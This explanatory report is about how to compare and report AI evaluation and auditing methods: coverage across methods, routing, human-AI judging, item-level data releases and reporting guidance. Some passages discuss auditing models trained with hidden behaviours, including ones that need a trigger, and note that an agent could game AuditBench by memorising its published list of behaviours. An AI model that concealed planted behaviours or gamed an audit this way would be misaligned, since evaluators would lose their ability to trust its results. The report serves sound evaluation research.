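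Hu had one model write five programs for each of about 1,000 coding problems, and repeated this three times. The first program was correct 72.3% of the time, and at least one of the five was correct 84.1% of the time, so choosing a correct program whenever there was one could have gained 11.7 points. Choosing with the tests supplied with each problem gained 8.1 points and never replaced a correct first program with a wrong one. Choosing with tests the model wrote gained only 2.7 points. Asking the model to pick the best program gained 3.5 points, because it corrected 199 cases where the first program was wrong but chose a wrong program in 98 cases where the first was correct.

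### Choosing a method for each case

Choosing one method in advance avoids the cost of running them all, but the chooser has to decide before seeing any results. If $Z$ is everything it knows about a case, the best success rate it could possibly achieve is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{m} P(\text{method } m \text{ succeeds} \mid Z)\Big].$$

Suppose two methods each solve half the cases, with no overlap. Their union coverage is 100%, but if nothing in $Z$ distinguishes the two halves, no chooser can do better than 50%.

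*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* used eight small open models on four benchmarks to measure how far choosers, the methods that pick which model to use for each question, fall short of a perfect choice. The share of questions that at least one model got right was 9.7 to 30.7 percentage points higher than the best single model's accuracy. The best chooser that saw only the question gained 1.4 to 2.6 points over that model, or 7.5–14.4% of the possible gain. After a correction for having picked the best of several choosers, the gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero on any benchmark.

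These percentages probably make choosers look worse than they are, because three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice and some of the lead on those will come from lucky guesses. But on GSM8K the best chooser gained only 1.5 of 20 points, and guessing can't explain that result because a model has to produce the number itself.

More elaborate choosers don't seem to help much. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 of them on five benchmarks and found that many reached a similar accuracy, far below the oracle. More training data, larger encoders and more thorough training added 1.24 points on average. The study suggests letting a model start on the task and using its partial answer to choose which model to use, since the question alone may not reveal which model will struggle.

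*Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* reports a more encouraging result. Fourteen models each answered 294 questions twice, covering seven kinds of task in three languages. A question counted as solved only if a model got it right both times. The best model solved 245 questions, and 274 were solved by at least one model. Assigning one model to each kind of task recovered 21 of the 29 extra questions. The final assignments also took language and price into account, and solved 262 questions at $3.33 per run, compared with $7.69 for the best single model.

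The accuracy gain is probably overestimated, because the same questions were used to build the table and to score it, and there were only 14 for each combination of task and language. The saving is large enough that it would probably persist on new questions.

The two studies don't contradict each other. In *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, each benchmark was mostly one kind of task, so a chooser had the much harder job of finding differences within that kind. How much of the lead depends on the kind of task also varies. According to figures in the same study, choosing in hindsight the best model for each LLMRouterBench dataset would raise accuracy from 68.0% to 73.1%, while at least one model was right on 91.6% of cases.

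An auditor who knows how the developer trained a model could choose a tool based on the training method, but not on the model's hidden behaviour.

### Combining human and AI judgement

One might expect people and AI models to complement each other better than two AI models do. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this on 3,957 items from eight datasets, covering tasks such as spotting deception or unsafe plans by AI agents. They chose datasets on which both people and models make mistakes.

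The most common answer among three human raters was right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet was right 65.3%. At least one of the two was right on 78.0% of items, though some of that lead over either alone is probably lucky guessing. Still, pairing people with either of two AI models produced at least one right answer on 78–79% of the test items, compared with 75% for pairing the two models with each other.

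The researchers then tried to choose between the human and AI answers automatically, mainly by comparing how confident each side was. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. Confidence didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones well enough, with an AUC of 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence and only 0.64 for agreement among the human raters.

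Giving the raters AI help made them less useful as a second opinion. When Sonnet gave them three candidate answers to choose from, they were right 61.7% of the time, about the same as before, but their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. When Google's Gemini instead divided the task into smaller parts, their overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but their accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

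Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so the help may not have caused all of the change. But an evaluator who looked only at the raters' mean score would have called the second kind of help an improvement. Asking people for their judgement before they see the AI's answer might preserve more of their corrections, though the study didn't test that.

### Spending the same budget on one method

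Running several methods usually costs more than running the single method they are compared with. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five AI models look for mistakes in 50 bioinformatics tasks, in which human experts had found 24 problems. Together the models found 20 of them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13. Counting only the problems that at least two models found would have left 15, and requiring three would have left 11, fewer than Opus found alone.

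The five models cost $14.38 and produced 383 findings, some of them duplicates, while Opus cost $5.98 and produced 66. The researchers took less than an hour to sort through all 272 findings that didn't match the experts' list. Five of the tasks appeared to have further mistakes. In this setting, it seems sensible to check anything that any of the models flags.

The need for five models is less clear. The same money would have paid for two runs of Opus or 27 of Gemini 3.0 Flash, and Tu and colleagues don't report how many problems those runs would have found. They found that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, following the same auditing method, matched 20 of the 24 problems by itself, though Claude Code matched only 14. The result also depends on how strict the scoring is. If partial matches count, Gemini 3.0 Flash alone found 23 problems, as many as all five models together, for $0.53.

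After one run of method A, the next run should go to whichever method is more likely to succeed where A failed. If a run of A costs $c_A$ and a run of B costs $c_B$, B is the better purchase when

$$\frac{1}{c_B}\sum_i (1-p_{A,i})\,p_{B,i} \;>\; \frac{1}{c_A}\sum_i (1-p_{A,i})\,p_{A,i},$$

where $p_{A,i}$ and $p_{B,i}$ are their chances of success on case $i$, and the runs are independent. Suppose A has a 90% chance on half the cases and 10% on the rest, while B has a 30% chance on all of them. A second run of A adds 9 points of coverage and a run of B adds 15, even though A's mean score is 50% and B's is 30%. The same sums over good cases give the added false alarms. A second run of A will often repeat its earlier false alarms, whereas B is likely to bring new ones.

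On the two AuditBench behaviours where Petri's transcripts made the most striking difference, combining a run with Petri and a run without it would have almost no advantage over two runs with Petri, even though the separate scores make the combination look obviously right. Based on the average success rates for each behaviour, two runs of the default agent would cover about 73%, while one run with Petri and one without would cover about 85%, as would two runs with Petri. This calculation ignores differences among the four models that share each behaviour, so it probably overstates the coverage from repeated runs.

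Evidence is mixed on whether combining different language models helps. *Scaling LLM Inference with Optimized Sample Compute Allocation* (2024) found that dividing a fixed number of attempts among several models and settings beat the best single configuration on most of six tasks, especially with a small budget. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) had a model merge several answers into one, and found that repeated answers from a single model worked surprisingly well in place of answers from different models. Weak answers probably do more harm when a model has to merge them than when one good attempt is enough.

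A portfolio is the better use of a budget when the other methods succeed on cases where the best one would keep failing, and someone can recognise those successes without too many false alarms. Dong's data checks came close to this, because the conventional program and the AI auditor caught different kinds of fault and raised very few false alarms. If the best method fails mostly by chance, running it again is simpler and often just as good. If nobody can tell which result is right, the budget is better spent on checking. In Hu's experiment, replacing the model's own tests with reliable ones gained another 5.4 points without generating any new candidates.

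## Publishing results case by case

Union coverage, Shapley values, the repeat-run baseline and most tests for luck can be computed from just a small table of the number of runs and successes for each method on each case. The order of the runs doesn't matter as long as they are independent. But someone has to read what the method produced to find out whether the judge scored a run correctly or why a run failed.

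### What a usable file contains

Each run should have its own row. These invented rows cover four planned runs of one auditing tool on one target model.

| Case | Method | Run | Status | Final output | Score | Judge | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T07 | M3 | 1 | Finished | "It opposes AI regulation" | 1 | J2 | $0.42 |
| T07 | M3 | 2 | Finished | "It flatters users" | 0 | J2 | $0.39 |
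| T07 | M3 | 3 | Timed out | None | Blank | None | $0.51 |
| T07 | M3 | 4 | Never started | None | Blank | None | $0.00 |

The codes refer to three companion files. The case file gives each test case's content, correct answer and any groupings, such as by hidden behaviour or training method. The method file gives the model version, prompts, tools, temperature and token budget. The judge file gives the judge's model version and instructions. Each row should also link to the full transcript, because readers can't check an agent's work from its last line alone.

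The tool succeeded in 50% of its finished runs, but its success rate is 33% if the timeout counts as a failure and 25% if the run that never started does too. A timeout should count against the tool if the tool caused it, but not if the evaluator's server went down, so the file needs to include the reason. An evaluator who enters a zero for every missing result counts them all as failures without telling the reader.

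In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) reran three older models on 14 benchmarks and compared the results with those published from HELM, Stanford's testing framework. On one reasoning test, the published answers from a model called Pythia were all empty and had scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia produced answers and scored low, but above zero. Anyone who saw only the published scores would have blamed the model for what was probably a fault in how it was run.

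On another benchmark, the two sets of results covered different questions even though both had used the same selection procedure, because the software that prepared the data had changed the order of the rows. A results file should therefore include the text of each case, or at least an identifier that doesn't depend on its position in a list.

### OpenEval

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), a position paper, argues that researchers should publish the content of every test case, the test conditions, the responses and the scores whenever law and ethics allow. Burnell and colleagues had already asked for case-by-case results in 2023. The newer paper also calls for a common format. Its main argument concerns validity, meaning whether a benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure. An average score can't show this, and outsiders can't investigate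 it without the individual responses.

To show that this is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 test cases. Each record begins with a test case, including its reference answers and the name and version of its benchmark. The responses follow, each with the model and settings that produced it and at least one score. The format stores the original question separately from the exact text the model received, because evaluators often add their own instructions or examples.

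The collection lacks results for many combinations of model and case. The number of models tested on each dataset ranges from 11 to 252, and the average case has about 67 responses. Anyone comparing methods would have to limit the table to cases on which all of them were tried.

The paper looked for faulty questions by checking whether the models that got a question right also tended to do well on the rest of the benchmark. It did this for 66 models' answers to 567 questions from MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice exam questions. The correlation was 0.84 for one good question, but near zero or negative for some others. It averaged about −0.02 across the 144 questions that fewer than a fifth of the models got right, possibly because many of the right answers were lucky guesses or some of the answer keys were wrong.

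MMLU-Pro, a newer version meant to be harder and cleaner, had a smaller share of suspicious questions. But at least 373 of the 1,000 questions were easy for the 72 more recent models tested on it, with average scores of 80% or more.

A low correlation justifies reading a question but not deleting it. With 66 models, chance alone will often produce a correlation of 0.1 in either direction. A negative correlation can also come from a method with a real specialty. In the ten-case table, cases 7 to 9 each have a correlation of −0.97 because only C, the weakest method overall, solves them. Deleting them would remove all the evidence that C complements A.

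The other analysis concerned bAbI Task 15, which is supposed to test simple deduction. In a typical question, wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, and the model has to say what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the questions by which models got them right, the groups mostly matched the answers. One group contained all the questions with the answer "sheep" and no others, another was almost entirely "wolf", and a third was almost entirely "mouse" and "cat". Some of the difference between models therefore seems to come from a tendency to answer with particular animals. A model that tends to answer "wolf" and one that tends to answer "sheep" would look complementary in a results table, even if neither was better at deduction.

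A similar analysis of MMLU-Pro found four groups that seemed to reflect kinds of reasoning more than school subjects. This is weaker evidence because GPT-5 proposed the group labels, which the researchers then revised.

### Other formats and logs

Every Eval Ever is a format for evaluation results and a public collection of them. Each evaluation has a summary file that records who ran it, on which model and with what settings. A second, optional file has a row for each test case. By May 2026 the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Over 70% of the results came from alphaXiv, which suggests that most are averages from published papers, which can't be used to measure overlap. Much of the context is also missing. For example, only 23% of results gave the temperature, averaged over the 31 source formats.

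The case-level file has fields for the input, the output or full transcript, the score, the tokens used and any error. It suits tests of a single model better than comparisons of auditing tools, where the target model is the test case and the tool is the method. It has no dedicated field for the tool or the run number, so an evaluator would have to put both in the general metadata.

Batzner and colleagues also provide programs that convert logs from other software. The one for the widely used LM Evaluation Harness turns a missing score into a zero and marks the answer wrong. An evaluator should count the missing scores before converting a file and mark them as missing again afterwards.

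Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software, is probably the easiest tool to start with for a new comparison. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect stores each case's input, output and score, and still writes a log when an evaluation fails. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* describes functions that turn these logs into a table, where each case has a row that includes any errors.

When someone retries a failed evaluation, Inspect writes a new log and reuses the finished cases where it can, so an analyst who loads every log in the folder could count those cases twice. Inspect also numbers cases automatically if they have no identifiers, and these numbers no longer match the same cases if someone shuffles them.

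HELM is now mainly useful for its older results. Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* says that volunteers have maintained it since June 2026. The code and leaderboards will stay available, but the leaderboards will get no new evaluations.

### How transcripts exposed an error in AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues found the faulty training data in AuditBench because they had kept the transcripts of their agent's investigations. They had a language model read 11,060 of them and look for strange behaviour that they hadn't planted. One recurring problem was that the target finished its answer and then invented the user's reply. A more specific search found this in 2,240 transcripts, about a fifth of the total, and all but five of those came from models trained with KTO.

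This led the researchers to the KTO training data. On average, 11.2% of the training pairs gave the model a user's message to imitate instead of an assistant's answer. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the share of responses flagged for invented user messages fell from 66.3% to 0.6% in the worst-affected model, and the remaining flags were false alarms.

The error would have been hard to spot from the scores alone, since the default agent's average barely changed after the rerun. The record of each target's training method was also essential, because it showed where the flagged transcripts came from.

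The scan also flagged other strange behaviours, but these appeared in less than 1% of about 17,000 new responses, so they may have been rare accidents. A scan like this can help researchers decide what to investigate, but they have to reproduce a problem before blaming the training.

Other evaluators have found different faults this way. UK AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found refusals and problems with tools. A refusal can score zero, just like a failed attempt, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model can do. UK AISI has since released Inspect Scout, which can search thousands of transcripts for refusals and other patterns.

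Corrected results also need a version number. The study of introspection adapters compared its method with AuditBench scores that probably predate the rerun, and a version number would have shown which scores it used. Every Eval Ever proposes leaving old records in place, linking each one to its correction and marking withdrawn records with a reason. Readers could then still reproduce an analysis that used the old data.

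### Reasons to hold data back

The usual objection to publishing test cases is contamination, meaning that a model trained on the questions and answers can do well from memory. AuditBench is unusually exposed to contamination because its paper lists all 14 hidden behaviours and the auditing agent gets ten guesses. An agent that had memorised the list and picked ten behaviours from it at random would succeed 71% of the time, compared with 58.0% for the best tool. Every target also calls itself PRISM-4, which would show the agent when to use the list.

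*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that secrecy makes contamination harder to prevent and detect. Developers can remove test questions from their training data only if they know what the questions are, and outsiders need a model's individual responses to look for signs of memorisation. This argument holds for developers who want to avoid contamination, but publication offers much less protection against careless or dishonest ones. The paper also proposes safeguards such as delayed release, but acknowledges that nobody has yet established how well they would work.

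Developers can also tune a method to known cases without any model memorising them. Detailed feedback makes this easier even when the answers are secret. On a test with four options per question, a developer could submit A for every question, then B, then C. If the organisers reported which answers were right each time, the developer would know the whole answer key after three submissions. Organisers can prevent this by limiting submissions or by publishing case-level results only after the competition closes.

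Hazardous content is a stronger reason for withholding text. Others can use a transcript of a successful attack to repeat it, and a model's answer about dangerous viruses could help someone cause harm. Delaying publication gives a developer time to block the attack, but it doesn't make the information about viruses safer. Transcripts may also contain private conversations, and the privacy or licensing restrictions on that material still apply even if readers have to register.

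Some researchers object to the extra work. The position paper points out that they have already generated the responses, so they mostly need to convert, check and upload them. That seems right for multiple-choice tests. Removing private or dangerous material from long agent transcripts could take much more work, which is a good reason to publish the outcomes first. Repeating the experiments would usually be more expensive than publishing the existing results. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning everything in their collection would cost roughly $220,000 to $370,000 at the prices of mid-range and top models, even if all the questions and answers were short.

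### What partial releases still allow

Most of these objections concern the text of test cases and responses, but measuring overlap requires only the outcome of each case. An evaluator can therefore often publish the whole results table and restrict access to the text.

| What the evaluator releases | What others can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes under anonymous identifiers | Measure coverage and overlap, calculate Shapley values and test for luck | They can't check the judge or find faulty cases |
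| Full data on request | Everything, if the evaluator approves them | Other readers have to trust the approved researchers |
| Full data after a delay | Everything, once the delay ends | The methods may be out of date by then |
| Full data except for a private subset | Everything on the public cases, and some checks for tuning | Small benchmarks have few cases to spare |

Anonymous identifiers must be the same for every method, and preferably in every later study, or nobody can combine the results. The table should also label each case's group, even if only with a code. Without these labels, readers can't change the mix of cases or calculate standard errors that account for related cases. In AuditBench, for example, they need to know which four targets share a behaviour.

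The case identifiers should be random. Every Eval Ever can identify a case by a hash, a short code calculated from the question and its reference answer. This helps match public cases across studies, but if the question is public and the answer is secret, someone could find the answer by calculating the code for each of the four options and seeing which one matches.

Access on request works best when the evaluator publishes the conditions and lets critics apply on the same terms as collaborators. An evaluator who delays the release should announce the date in advance, so that disappointing results are not a reason to postpone it.

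If a method does much worse on the private cases than on the public ones, it may have been tuned to the public cases, or the private cases may be harder. Comparing its drop with that of other methods helps to show which explanation is right. The private subset should contain whole groups of targets that share a behaviour, because a developer who knows a behaviour from one public target could recognise it in a private one.

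This check is weak for a benchmark as small as AuditBench. If it kept four of its 14 behaviours private, and success rates again varied across behaviours with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the difference between a tool's public and private scores would have a standard error of about 18 points. Only a very large drop would be convincing.

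## What an evaluation report should disclose

Most readers will never open a file of case-by-case outcomes, so the report has to include enough information for them to judge the comparison. The table lists ten things to disclose, most important first, and for each one, the mistake readers could make if it is left out.

| | What to disclose | What readers could wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|---|
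| 1 | Every method tried, including those dropped | The winner is as good as its score, even if it was the luckiest of 20 |
| 2 | Settings, and the cases used for tuning | A tool fitted to these cases will do as well on new ones |
| 3 | Budget per method | One method is better, when it only had more attempts or tokens |
| 4 | Runs per method on each case | A single lucky success is a real strength |
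| 5 | False alarms on cases with nothing to find | A tool that suspects every model is a good detector |
| 6 | Uncertainty, and whether it covers new cases | A small lead shows which method is better |
| 7 | Results by kind of case | The ranking holds for any mix of cases |
| 8 | Union coverage beside the repeat-run baseline | The methods complement each other, when repeating one would cover as much |
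| 9 | Each method's added coverage | A low-scoring method is useless, or a high-scoring one is essential |
| 10 | Cases that no method solved | Running all the methods would catch everything |

A short report needs at least the first six items. Readers can't work out the first five from the scores, and without the sixth they will probably treat every small lead as real. The report can leave out the last four if it links to a published results table that labels each case by kind, because readers can calculate them from that table. Otherwise it needs all ten.

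A report should first disclose the methods the evaluator tried and dropped, because leaving them out can distort every other number. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 versions of a tool once on each of 50 cases, and every version has a 40% chance of success each time. If the results are independent, the best version will score about 53% on average by luck. The usual standard error for one version, about 7 points, doesn't account for picking the best of 20. An evaluator may also drop a tool for its low mean score even though it was the only one to succeed on some cases. The report needs only one line per dropped method, stating what it was, how many cases the evaluator tried it on and why the evaluator dropped it.

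Evaluators have to plan from the start to measure false alarms, because they need to include cases with nothing to find. AuditBench reports most of the items on the list, including the token budget, the runs per cell, the targets used for tuning and the results for each training method. But every target in its main results has a hidden behaviour.

### A one-page example

In this hypothetical comparison, an evaluator tests a model with three methods: asking it many varied questions (Prompter), having it write the user's messages (Sampler), and reading its internal activations (Lens). The page starts with a description of how the evaluator made the comparison.

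| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Methods tried | Prompter, Sampler and Lens. A fourth tool, Steerer, dropped after finding 1 of 6 behaviours in a pilot |
| Settings and tuning | Same agent and instructions for every tool. Tuning on the six pilot models only, none of them used below |
| Test cases | 40 models, each with a different hidden behaviour (20 ordinary, 20 needing a trigger), and 20 clean models |
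| Budget | $2 per run for every tool |
| Runs | 4 per tool on each model, 720 in total, all finished |
| Scoring | One final answer per run, which names a behaviour or reports nothing found |
| Unsolved cases | 5 behaviours (1 ordinary, 4 triggered) that no tool found in any run |

The next table gives the results for each tool. The intervals apply to new behaviours drawn from the same mix. A tool's added coverage is how much the combined coverage from running every tool once would fall if that tool were left out.

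| Result | Prompter | Sampler | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score (95% interval) | 42.5% (35–50%) | 40.0% (29–51%) | 20.0% (13–27%) |
| Ordinary behaviours | 75.0% | 42.5% | 32.5% |
| Triggered behaviours | 10.0% | 37.5% | 7.5% |
| False alarms per run on clean models | 15.0% | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| Added coverage, in points | 18.3 | 17.5 | 4.4 |

The last table compares ways of spending $6 on each model. Sampler is the repeat-run baseline because three runs of it cover more cases than three runs of either other tool.

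| Three runs | Behaviours found at least once | Clean models with at least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each tool | 66.9% | 45.2% |
| Three runs of Sampler | 65.6% | 22.5% |
| One run of Prompter and two of Sampler | 71.3% | 27.5% |

Prompter scores 32.5 points higher than Sampler at finding ordinary behaviours (95% interval 18 to 47) but 27.5 points lower at finding triggered ones (8 to 47). Their overall scores are too close to show which would do better on new behaviours with the same mix of types. One run of each tool finds about as many behaviours as three runs of Sampler (a difference of 1 point, give or take 10) but raises twice as many false alarms. Replacing Lens's run with a second Sampler run appears to find more behaviours with fewer false alarms, but the evaluator picked that combination after seeing the results and would have to test it on new models. The results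 don't show whether a larger budget would have uncovered the five unsolved behaviours, or how Lens would do with a different agent.

### Existing guidance

Several texts cover parts of this list, and none is binding in itself. *What information should AI evaluators share?* is a post by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes. The network's own guide for outside evaluators is *Best Practice* (2026). Researchers have also proposed two voluntary standards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons, and *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers AI evaluations in general.

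The US guidance, AI 800-2, is voluntary and covers automated benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented the first draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The international network's guide, completed in July, still refers to that draft. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) asked for comments on a separate draft about how much AI improves people's performance.

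The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet legally binding duties under the AI Act.

| Guidance | What it covers | What it leaves out or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISED | Purpose, methods, model settings, confidence intervals, limitations and conflicts of interest | Case-by-case results, number of runs and dropped methods |
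| International network | A record of each change made while tuning a test, and human checks of automated grading | How to interpret results. Tests of agents, safeguards and behavioural tendencies are outside its scope |
| STREAM | Number of test items and runs, mean or maximum score, uncertainty, and results under other conditions | Case-by-case results. Even a plot of how scores vary is optional |
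| *Evaluation Cards* | Test settings, who reported each score, and scores for parts of a benchmark | Its breakdown of scores stops above the individual case |
| NIST draft | Uncertainty, qualified claims, transcripts and, as something to consider, case-by-case results | How much results on the same case vary between runs |
| EU code | Internal validity, external validity and reproducibility | Whether showing these requires case-by-case results |

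Most of this guidance is about testing one model at a time, so it offers little help with overlap between methods. The network's guide would be the most useful for dropped methods, because it tells evaluators who adjust a test repeatedly to document what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. Anyone comparing auditing tools could keep the same record, though the guide doesn't cover such comparisons.

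In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues want a report to give results under major variations, such as different safeguards or tools, or to state that no variations were tested. They developed 28 criteria with feedback from 23 experts, and an evaluation can earn full, half or no credit on each. Credit depends only on reporting, so a badly designed evaluation can score well if its report describes it fully.

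One of their example answers shows why a report needs more than a mean, a maximum and an interval. In it, an imaginary model averages 47.3% over ten runs of a benchmark, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points between runs and a best run of 68.8%. The 95% interval, 42.1–52.5%, is almost identical to one calculated from the ten overall scores alone, so it seems to leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. The maximum can also mislead, because if each question is marked right or wrong, the share answered correctly in at least one run could be anywhere from 68.8% to 100%. That share matters more than the best run's score if someone who wants dangerous information can ask repeatedly.

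ISED recommends confidence intervals in almost all evaluations, and warns that two models may not differ if their intervals overlap. But checking for overlap can miss real differences, as with the AuditBench tools. A paired comparison is better, but readers need the case-by-case results to make one.

The NIST draft goes furthest towards recommending that evaluators publish case-by-case results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* that the draft also recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and limiting claims to what the benchmark was meant to test.

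The Princeton researchers asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, whereas the draft treats the number of runs per case mainly as a choice between cost and precision. They argue that a developer can fix an AI agent much more easily if it always fails on the same tasks. They used five runs per task in their own research, and want evaluators to report how much the results on each task varied. Reporting this variation would also help in comparing methods, because the repeat-run baseline depends on it.

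### Current practice

Reuel and colleagues applied *Evaluation Cards* to more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and type of score, and found that 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, usually the temperature or the limit on answer length. In tests of AI agents, the evaluation plan and limits were always missing. In 180 cases, a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported on the same model and benchmark. The outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

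These figures probably make reporting look somewhat worse than it is. The data come largely from the Every Eval Ever collection, so a setting reported in a developer's appendix can count as missing if it never reached the database. The typical benchmark had only 3 of the 28 documentation fields that *Evaluation Cards* checks for (10.7%). But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card describing how they work, so the low figure may partly reflect how many cards existed or could be matched. The gap between developers and outsiders is also hard to interpret, because the two groups' results may have reached the collection in different ways.

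The audit also shows that comparing bare averages from different sources is risky. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where more than one organisation had reported the same type of score, the results differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 comparisons. Some of those differences could be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

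Government evaluators have published more detail. CAISI, the NIST centre behind the AI 800-2 draft, assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2, reported 95% confidence intervals and described its methods in appendices. (The centre is now called CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.) One of the report's main charts places each model on a single scale, on which a model 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a task. The scale is reasonable for comparing general ability, but it can't show whether two models solve different tasks.

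There is less evidence about system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. McCaslin and colleagues complain that these reports often omit basic details of how developers ran their tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three system cards with the STREAM standard, but all three date from spring 2025, before STREAM came out. Neither that comparison nor the larger audit shows how often current system cards omit methods that developers tried and dropped.

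### Reports that give only mean scores

Readers who have only the mean scores can still work out limits on union coverage. As with the ten-case table, one run of each method covers at least the highest mean score and at most the sum of the mean scores, capped at 100%. In the invented comparison, the mean scores are 42.5%, 40% and 20%, so the combined coverage of the three tools is between 42.5% and 100%, a range too wide to be much help.

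Separate scores for ordinary and triggered behaviours considerably narrow the possible range of the three tools' combined coverage. These scores imply that the tools together find between 75% and 100% of the ordinary behaviours and between 37.5% and 55% of the triggered ones. The two kinds are equally common, so overall coverage must be between 56.3% and 77.5%. The true figure was 66.9%. Evaluators who can't publish case-by-case results for security reasons can therefore still give readers a good deal of information by reporting averages for each kind of case.

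By the same reasoning, Lens can add at most its own mean score of 20 points, and might add nothing. A reader who sees only averages can rule out a large contribution from a low-scoring method but can't tell whether a high-scoring one contributes anything.

The upper limit applies only when each method gets one run per case. Some reports count a case as solved if any of several runs succeeded. In the example, at least one of 12 runs succeeded on 35 of the 40 behaviours, or 87.5%, compared with the 77.5% limit for one run of each tool. Readers therefore need to know how many runs a coverage figure includes before comparing it with the averages.

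To find out more, the reader can ask the report's authors:

1. Which other methods or settings did you try, and did you drop any after seeing results on these cases?
2. How many runs and how much money or computation did each method get, and did one success in several runs count as solving a case?
3. Did you tune any method on the cases you then used to score it?
4. How often did each method report a problem where there was none?
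5. How many cases did no method solve, and how many did only one method solve?
6. How many cases would your best method solve with the whole budget to itself?
7. Can you share the outcomes for each case and run, even with anonymous labels?

The last request is the most useful, because a complete table would answer the fifth question. It would also answer the fourth if the authors tested clean cases, and usually the sixth if it includes enough repeated runs. If the authors can't share the table, the answer to the fifth question is the best substitute, because the number of cases that no method solved gives the union coverage exactly. The authors would still need to answer the first and third questions, because the table doesn't record what they tried before making it.
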